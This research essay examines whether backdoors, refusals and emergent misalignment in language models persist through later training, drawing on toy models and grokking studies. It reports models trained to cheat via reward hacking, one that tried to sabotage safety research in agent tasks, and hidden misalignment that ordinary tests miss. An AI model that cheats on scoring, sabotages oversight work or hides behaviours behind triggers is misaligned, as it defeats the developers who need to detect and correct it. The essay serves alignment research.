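This resembles the way pirate training suppressed the insult, but the probe is weaker evidence of suppression than it looks. Cao and colleagues note that models can already distinguish harmful from harmless requests before any safety training, so the distinction may have survived because pretraining created it. Safety training added the link from that distinction to a refusal, and that link changed. When the researchers fitted a new probe just before the answer, it recovered some but not all of the lost separation. Quick recovery is better evidence of suppression, provided that a model with no earlier safety training would need more examples to learn the same refusals.

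### Flaws that safety training does not reach

The other half of the prediction is that bad behavior should survive if it appears only in settings that safety training doesn't cover. Much of the evidence involves emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in many unrelated ways. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without telling the user may also praise Nazis or give dangerous advice.

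*Conditional misalignment*, from a group that includes Owain Evans, tested whether harmless data removes the problem. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless chat examples. Afterwards the model looked almost entirely well behaved on ordinary questions. When the researchers used a system prompt to request answers as Python strings, which resembled the insecure-code data, misaligned answers appeared at about ten times the ordinary rate. The rate was still only 0.41 percent, and most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight test questions. So the later training had removed nearly all the misbehavior even in a context it never included, but it left a trace that ordinary tests would probably miss.

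Mixing the two kinds of data produced a much larger hidden effect. With 20 percent insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time under the coding prompt, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2 percent of the time. Without that prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4 and 2.1 percent even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code. In another mixture, poisonous ingredients appeared only in fish recipes. The resulting model gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but sometimes gave misaligned advice on doing so in the maritime industry.

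Both views predict the difference between the two procedures. Training on a mixture keeps reinforcing the bad behavior in coding or seafood contexts while the harmless examples suppress it everywhere else, so the model learns to separate the contexts. When the harmless data comes afterwards, nothing reinforces the bad behavior anymore, and the harmless examples can weaken it through whatever the contexts share. A flaw therefore seems most likely to survive later training when the original training data included both the flaw and its exceptions, as the data for a planted backdoor does.

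In a more realistic case from Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring to get a high reward without doing the task properly. They then used RL to train it on coding tasks where it could cheat this way. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in other ways. Further safety training on chat-style prompts fixed its behavior in chats, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks, where it acts over many steps. One consequence, Evans said in an interview with Qureshi (2026), was that the model tried to sabotage safety research while helping with it in a real codebase.

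The chat training had limited effect on agent tasks, presumably because they look so different from chats and because the model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Backdoors follow the same rule, except that the behavior is tied to a trigger instead of a whole kind of task. The good behavior that the model learned in chats did not carry over to agent tasks either, so the bad behavior lasted because the later training didn't reach it, not because it was inherently more durable.

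### Can breadth protect a behavior?

Breadth could also help a habit persist, because if training on ordinary tasks can erode a broad habit from many directions, it should be able to reinforce one the same way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, replaced 5 percent of a standard RL data mix with conversations that rewarded what OpenAI calls beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They compared the result with a model that had the same amount of RL on the standard mix alone.

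The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests that weren't part of its training, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points over all 53. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant. When the researchers took all the special conversations from health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests, including tests for deception and cheating on code. Training on the multi-domain conversations with a reward for general helpfulness produced no significant gains, so the improvement seems to have come from the choice of reward rather than the subject matter. Part of the improvement came from refusing more often, but most tests still showed gains when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused.

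Rewarding good behavior in medical conversations also strengthened it in programming, which the special data didn't cover. This is the clearest sign that breadth can help. If a developer keeps training any part of a broad habit, the rest may benefit. A backdoor with an arbitrary trigger gets little of this help because almost nothing else in training resembles it.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then tested whether the gains would hold under pressure, first by telling the models to act as a bad medical adviser. Average scores on five health tests, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.251 for the comparison model and by 0.119 for the trait-trained one. A prompt asking for careful medical help improved both models about equally, so the trait-trained model hadn't simply become less responsive to instructions. But a behavior that resists a hostile prompt might still be lost under further training.

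The second test did involve training. The researchers fine-tuned two models, one trait-trained and one from before any RL, to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice.

| Test | Fall in score, model without RL | Fall in score, trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
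| Following OpenAI's written rules for model behavior | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Trait training gave little protection on HealthBench, where the new data directly contradicted the old behavior. It did more to limit how far the damage spread. Training on bad medical advice made the model without RL behave badly in general, but this happened much less in the trait-trained model. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that breadth only exposes a behavior to damage, since a habit that spans medicine and everything else should then have been easy to damage through medicine.

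The comparison can't show that the traits themselves provided the protection, because the other model had no RL at all. Ordinary RL might have had the same effect, as the researchers acknowledge. RL could have made good behavior stronger, or it could have reduced the overlap between medical advice and everything else. Measuring gradients before and during the harmful training would help distinguish these explanations. The result is also at odds with OpenAI's midtraining study, where the effects of documents about well-behaved AI mostly faded in realistic tests, although that study used a different kind of training both before and after.

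More of the later training examples can affect a broad behavior, and their content determines whether they strengthen or weaken it. Ordinary training data is mostly honest, so it may well reinforce honesty. But it contains many helpful answers and very few refusals, which leaves refusal unusually vulnerable for a behavior that developers care about so much. The trait-trained models were fine-tuned on deliberately harmful data, not on the harmless instruction data that erodes refusals, so harmless fine-tuning could still erode their gains.

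Attackers and developers also need different levels of reliability. An attacker needs a backdoor to work on only one trigger, and perhaps only some of the time, whereas a developer needs refusals to hold across every kind of harmful request. Evans pointed out to Qureshi that if a billion people use a chatbot every month, really bad behavior in one conversation out of a thousand would affect a great many of them. Even if later training eroded both behaviors by the same amount, the backdoor could still be useful to the attacker when the refusals were too unreliable for the developer.

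## Does the continued-reinforcement argument confuse timing with overlap?

Training can reinforce a behavior only if the current data calls on it in some way. A behavior that is still being reinforced therefore has positive gradient overlap with that data, however long ago the network learned it. When reinforced behaviors outlast others, they have been rewarded more recently, but current examples also push the weights toward them, so the comparison can't show that recency contributed to their persistence. If this objection to the continued-reinforcement view is right, it would explain why so much ordinary experience with neural networks seems to support that view.

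Recent reinforcement and gradient overlap don't always occur together. Backdoors triggered by an open request for the behavior lasted longer than backdoors with arbitrary triggers, although no later example rewarded the behavior. If incidental overlap preserved the longer-lasting backdoors, they depended on the later data but not on recent reward for the behavior itself. A defender of the continued-reinforcement argument could count this effect as reinforcement too, but then "reinforcement" would just mean positive overlap.

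### The four premises

The argument begins with the claim that later training keeps changing the network and occasionally reorganizes it. This is well established for small networks. *ILDR* (2026), a paper on detecting grokking early, describes how a network's internal representations keep reorganizing after the training loss has flattened, sometimes for thousands of steps. The mechanisms around an old behavior may therefore still be changing when the loss curve is flat. It is much less clear whether large language models go through anything as sudden in their later training.

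The next premise, that gradient descent lowers the current loss and does nothing specifically to preserve existing behavior, is undisputed. The problem is the inference from this premise that a behavior survives a large change only if current training rewards it. If the evidence for that inference is that reinforced behaviors tend to survive, the argument does confuse timing with overlap.

The step could still be true for another reason. *Sharp Left Turn* suggests that a coherent agent might store its goals differently from the loose heuristics it replaced, so it might not use what they had stored. This claim about mechanism doesn't depend on confusing recency with overlap.

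The conclusion that unrewarded behavior fades by the time the network reorganizes combines two predictions. The first is that the behavior fades gradually with age, an effect the timing studies failed to isolate. The second is that the behavior is lost suddenly when the network reorganizes, and only this second prediction follows from the proposed mechanism.

### No gradient also means no repair

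The best defense of the continued-reinforcement argument is that a behavior may stop working even when its own weights haven't changed. A zero gradient doesn't remove the behavior, but it also doesn't repair it if changes elsewhere in the network disrupt it.

The earlier two-weight model can't show this, because it has only one layer. Suppose instead that the output is

v × (a + c × t)

where t marks the trigger as before. The weight a carries the ordinary answer, c carries the effect of the trigger, and v is a second layer that scales both. Suppose also that a negative output means the insult.

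| | v | a | c | Clean output | Triggered output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Reorganized, smaller v | 0.5 | 2 | −2 | +1 | 0 |
| Reorganized, larger v | 2 | 0.5 | −2 | +1 | −3 |

The clean output is correct in every row, so clean examples have no residual error to drive a correction. Even if they had one, they wouldn't change c, because its gradient is proportional to t, which is 0 on clean examples. Only triggered examples could restore the original −1. With the other two weights fixed, they would have to move c to −4 in the second row and −1 in the third.

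So the reply works, but it doesn't fully support the continued-reinforcement view. The insult disappears in one reorganization and becomes three times as strong in the other. Without maintenance, the behavior should drift, but it could become either weaker or stronger. In a large network, a behavior probably depends on many parts working together, so a random change would break it more often than strengthen it. This is plausible, but the example doesn't establish it.

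Clean training alone wouldn't cause such a reorganization. The clean loss is zero wherever v × a = 1, so no gradient moves the weights from one row to another. Changing the clean target to +3 and then back to +1 wouldn't cause it either. Gradient descent with small steps on clean inputs keeps v² − a² constant, so the weights would return to v = a = 1 and the insult would return too.

Something else has to change the weights, such as a new task that uses the same second layer. Suppose the output on some new kind of input is just v, and the target is 0.5. Training on this task together with the clean inputs ends at v = 0.5 and a = 2, the values in the second row, without any example containing the trigger.

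The triggered output starts rising from −1 toward 0 at the first step, because the kernel between the new task and the triggered input is a + c = −1 and the new task's residual is −0.5, so their product is positive. A researcher who compared only clean and triggered inputs would miss this and predict that the insult will survive, since at the start the tangent kernel between them is a(a + c) + v² = −1 + 1 = 0 and the clean residual is also zero.

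The reply therefore refutes the overlap view if "overlap" means overlap with the data that most resembles the behavior, or overlap measured once at the start, but not if it covers all the later data throughout training. When small gradient steps cause a reorganization, any damage they do to the behavior is the sum of the negative overlaps along the way. However, this broader version of the view does little more than add up the damage, and it gives a forecast only if someone can estimate in advance what the overlap will be during the reorganization.

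Weight decay can slowly erase a behavior, as it would in the two-weight model, even when no training example pushes against it. *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out that decay mostly acts as a regularizer in ordinary training because the data is revisited, but can act as a forgetting mechanism in continual learning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) cites evidence that decay can make language models forget individual benchmark questions they saw in pretraining.

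An advocate of the overlap view could treat weight decay as another term in the later loss, with a gradient that opposes the behavior. That is legitimate, but the advocate would then have to give up the idea that a behavior persists as long as no training example opposes it.

### Kumar and colleagues on fine-tuning

The three-weight model is a very small case of a network that Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analyzed mathematically in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Their network multiplies the input by a table of weights to get a set of features (a and c in the model above), then multiplies the features by a second layer called the head (v). They asked how fine-tuning affects the network's output on inputs unlike any in the fine-tuning data.

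The gradient of the weight matrix is always a combination of the training inputs. If a direction in input space is perpendicular to all of them, as the trigger direction is to clean inputs, its features never change. But the head, which all inputs share, does change. The head and the features of familiar inputs adjust to each other. The harm occurs on unfamiliar inputs, because their features stay the same and no longer suit the head. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, a follow-up, defines feature distortion as this failure to update features outside the training data.

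Suppose a developer replaces the head in the three-weight model with v = 0.5, keeping a = 1 and c = −2, and then trains on clean inputs. If only the head can change, v returns to 1 and the triggered output to −1. If all the weights can change, training ends at about v = 0.83 and a = 1.20. The clean output is again +1, but the triggered output is only about −0.66.

Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that if the pretrained features are good enough and the head starts from random or zero weights, the error on unfamiliar inputs stays above a fixed positive amount throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early doesn't avoid it. They also tested image networks on ten datasets that differed from the training images, such as photographs for a network trained on sketches.

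| What the researchers trained | Average accuracy, familiar kinds of picture | Average accuracy, unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| The head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| The head first, then all the weights | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Two results limit what this implies for planted or trained behaviors. In one of the datasets, the features of unfamiliar pictures moved nearly 90 percent as far during fine-tuning as those of familiar ones, so features that get no gradient are an idealization, at least in deep networks. Kumar and colleagues also prove that if the features are perfect and the head already fits them, fine-tuning never harms performance on unfamiliar inputs. A developer who continues training a chatbot normally keeps its existing output layer, which is closer to this case than to starting with a random head. Their results show that changes elsewhere in the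 network can damage a behavior, but ordinary later training may cause little damage of this kind.

It also matters whether the damage is permanent. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar model and distinguishes a feature that has faded or become entangled with others from an intact feature that later layers misread. Later layers can't recover what the first kind of damage destroys, but realigning them fixes the second. The insult in the second row of the table has the second kind of damage. Returning v and a to 1 would bring it back without any triggered examples, much as training a pirate model to talk normally brought back the insult in Llama.

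Masip and colleagues also find that a feature is harder to leave undisturbed when many later computations read from the same layer. With one readout, a feature that the new task activates but doesn't need can usually lie in a direction the readout ignores. Each additional readout leaves fewer such directions. Language models reuse their internal features for many purposes, so this is some reason not to expect zero overlap in them.

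### What continued reinforcement does

Continued reinforcement might help a behavior survive by opposing erosion, by repairing damage after a reorganization, or by making the behavior stronger than it was. People who argue for continued reinforcement usually don't distinguish between these mechanisms, which have different implications.

In most experiments with replay, which means mixing old training examples into later training, the later training opposes the earlier behavior. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), networks learned a rule of conduct from humans and then trained in a sandbox that rewarded only finishing the task. After the sandbox, networks trained with REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm, broke the rule with a probability of at most 0.0001 if they had full replay. Without replay, the probability was 1.0 in every run. But the sandbox pushed the networks toward breaking the rule,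 so both views predict this result.

The same experiment in reverse is more informative about age. After 2,000 generations in the sandbox followed by 20,000 with humans, another kind of network with full replay still broke the rule about 10 percent of the time. The sandbox made up roughly 9 percent of its history, so the old experience seems to have counted in proportion to its amount, regardless of its age.

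*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports an apparent effect of timing that could also reflect overlap. The researchers trained a trait into a model and also used ordinary answers that the model had written itself. These answers preserved both the trait and the model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, when they were mixed in from the start. When the same answers were added only after the trait training, they restored the GPQA score but eroded the trait. (The second result comes from a separate run, so the researchers advise comparing only the direction of the effect.) The mixture contained examples of the trait throughout training, which could oppose the erosion, while the later training had no such examples.

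The overlap view can fully explain cases where old and new examples push a behavior in opposite directions. Their gradients add up, and the behavior moves in the direction of the sum.

Repair is harder for the view to explain, because its simple form didn't predict any damage. Once triggered examples return to the training data, their overlap with the damaged behavior is positive, so training on them repairs it. The size of the effect should depend on the damage, since an intact behavior leaves almost no error for replay to correct. *Neural Succession* (2026) found a pattern of this kind in networks that learned one task after another. The benefit per example from the first replayed examples had a correlation of 0.70 with how much the network forgot without any replay. But opposition predicts much the same correlation, because replay also has more to counteract where the new task pushes harder.

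Replay can repair a behavior after other training has damaged it, but it can oppose that training only while the training is still under way. A defender of the continued-reinforcement view has to rely on repair, because in the disputed case later training leaves the behavior alone, so replay has nothing to oppose.

Strengthening is separate from overlap. Zhan and colleagues' backdoors with near-zero overlap survived at very different rates depending on how strongly the model had learned them, so an explanation based on overlap must also include strength. This doesn't support recency, though, because a single long stage of training can make a behavior just as strong as reinforcement spread over many stages.

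### Evidence from networks that reorganize

A few experiments track a learned behavior as a network changes how it solves its task. The clearest ones are about in-context learning, in which a model works out an answer from examples in its prompt instead of from facts stored in its weights.

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on sequences of eight labeled pictures of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth picture to label. Three of the eight always showed the same character as the ninth, so a network could find a match and copy its label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so a network could instead memorize the labels. To see which method a network was using, the researchers tested it on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, where only copying gives the right answer.

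Copying appeared first and then faded, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier work missed this because it stopped after 500,000 steps, a hundredth of the length of the longest run here. Copying would have given the right answer on every sequence throughout training. If rewarding a behavior's outputs were enough to preserve it through a reorganization, copying should have survived.

Singh and colleagues suspect that memorizing eventually has a slight advantage because the matching step in copying is never perfectly sharp, and that the two methods compete for space in the network. Two results fit this explanation. Wider networks lost copying more slowly, and weight decay preserved it, apparently because copying needs smaller weights than memorizing thousands of labels. Weight decay evidently favors whichever solution needs smaller weights, even when that is the older behavior.

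The follow-up by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined a two-layer version. Copying gave way to a hybrid strategy, in which the network recalled the label it had memorized for the last picture but still needed to find that label somewhere in the prompt. The second layer hardly changed during the switch. When the researchers gave the final second layer to networks from various points in training, all but the very earliest behaved as they had before. When they instead froze the embedding and first layer, the behavior stopped changing.

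This resembles the three-weight model fairly closely. One part stayed intact, the part it worked with took on a different role, and the behavior disappeared. In the three-weight model, the later layer changed and the earlier weight did not, while here it was the other way around. Sequences with reassigned labels would have corrected the problem, since memorized labels fail on them, but the training data contained none. These sequences correspond to the missing triggered examples in the three-weight model.

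Singh and colleagues then removed copying's disadvantage by making one of the pictures in the prompt identical to the picture the network had to label. Copying now persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer one. Both versions of the data rewarded the answers that copying gives on every sequence, so the reward was equally recent in both. A small difference in how well copying fit the data decided whether it lasted. Recency can't easily explain this, but gradients can if we count small ones that act for a long time.

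Competition may be only part of the explanation. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) studies another setting in which a general solution appears and later gives way to a more specialized one. It describes one explanation of transient in-context learning, which is that in-context learning appears because it is at first more accurate than memorizing for rare classes. It also raises the question of why a less accurate general solution would fade later in training.

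*To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) provides an even plainer case. It trained small networks to add numbers modulo a fixed number, with some of the answers in the training data deliberately wrong. With regularization such as weight decay, a network first learned both the general rule and the wrong answers, then abruptly unlearned the wrong answers and gave the true ones. When 35 percent of the training answers were wrong, accuracy on the training data fell from 100 percent to about 65 percent. Training had kept reinforcing the wrong answers until the end, so continued reinforcement is not enough for a behavior to persist.

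Without regularization, the same kind of network learned the general rule but also kept the wrong answers. Separate groups of neurons handled the rule and the wrong answers, and the researchers could remove the memorizing neurons without harming the rule. So grokking doesn't automatically erase what a network learned before it. In this case, regularization made the difference by pushing the network to be simpler. Weight decay converted the memorizing neurons to the general rule. Batch normalization, which rescales a layer's activity, mostly left them in place and reduced their output, which looks like suppression.

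All these networks trained on the same kind of data before and after the change, and training rewarded the answers in question throughout. The experiments show that continued reward isn't enough to make a behavior persist, but they can't show whether it is necessary. To test that, someone would have to leave a behavior unrewarded during a reorganization and see whether it persists.

### An experiment that would separate the views

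A good first experiment would use a small network that learns modular addition, because researchers know roughly when it groks. While the network was still memorizing, they could train it to give a wrong answer whenever the input contained an extra symbol. They would plant several such behaviors in separate copies and measure each one's gradient overlap with the later training data. They would then choose one group with overlap near zero and another with clearly negative overlap, matched for strength by log-odds. During later training, half of each group would get occasional triggered examples and the other half would get none.

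The views make different predictions only for the copies with near-zero overlap and no replay. The planted behavior should be lost when the network groks if the continued-reinforcement view is right, but should survive if the overlap view is right. The other three groups are useful mainly for checking that replay and negative overlap have their expected effects in this network.

A loss of the behavior at the right moment wouldn't be enough to identify the cause. The researchers would also need to recompute the overlap throughout the transition and add it up. If the total accounted for the loss, the reorganization would have acted through gradients that a measurement at the start had missed, as with the new task in the three-weight model. If it didn't, the cause would be something like noise, large steps or decay. Decay is the easiest to rule out, because Doshi and colleagues' networks learned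 the general rule even without explicit regularization. Drift would be the likely cause if the behavior grew stronger in some runs and weaker in others.

The experiment also needs control runs of the same length in which no reorganization occurs. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) predicts that the logarithm of the waiting time before grokking is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate, so one way to get such runs is to use larger batches, which should delay the transition a great deal. But larger batches also reduce the noise in each step, which might protect the behavior for unrelated reasons. It would help to compare runs that happen to grok early or late at the same settings. Researchers should also repeat the experiment at several learning rates, as *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs*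 recommends for tests of this kind, because survival at a single low rate could mean that the run was too short.

Finally, the researchers could give a fixed number of triggered examples only before, only during, or only after the transition. If early examples worked best, reinforcement would mainly be strengthening the behavior. If examples during the transition worked best, it would mainly be opposing erosion. If a few examples afterwards restored the behavior much faster than a fresh network could learn it, reinforcement would be repairing something that was still largely there.
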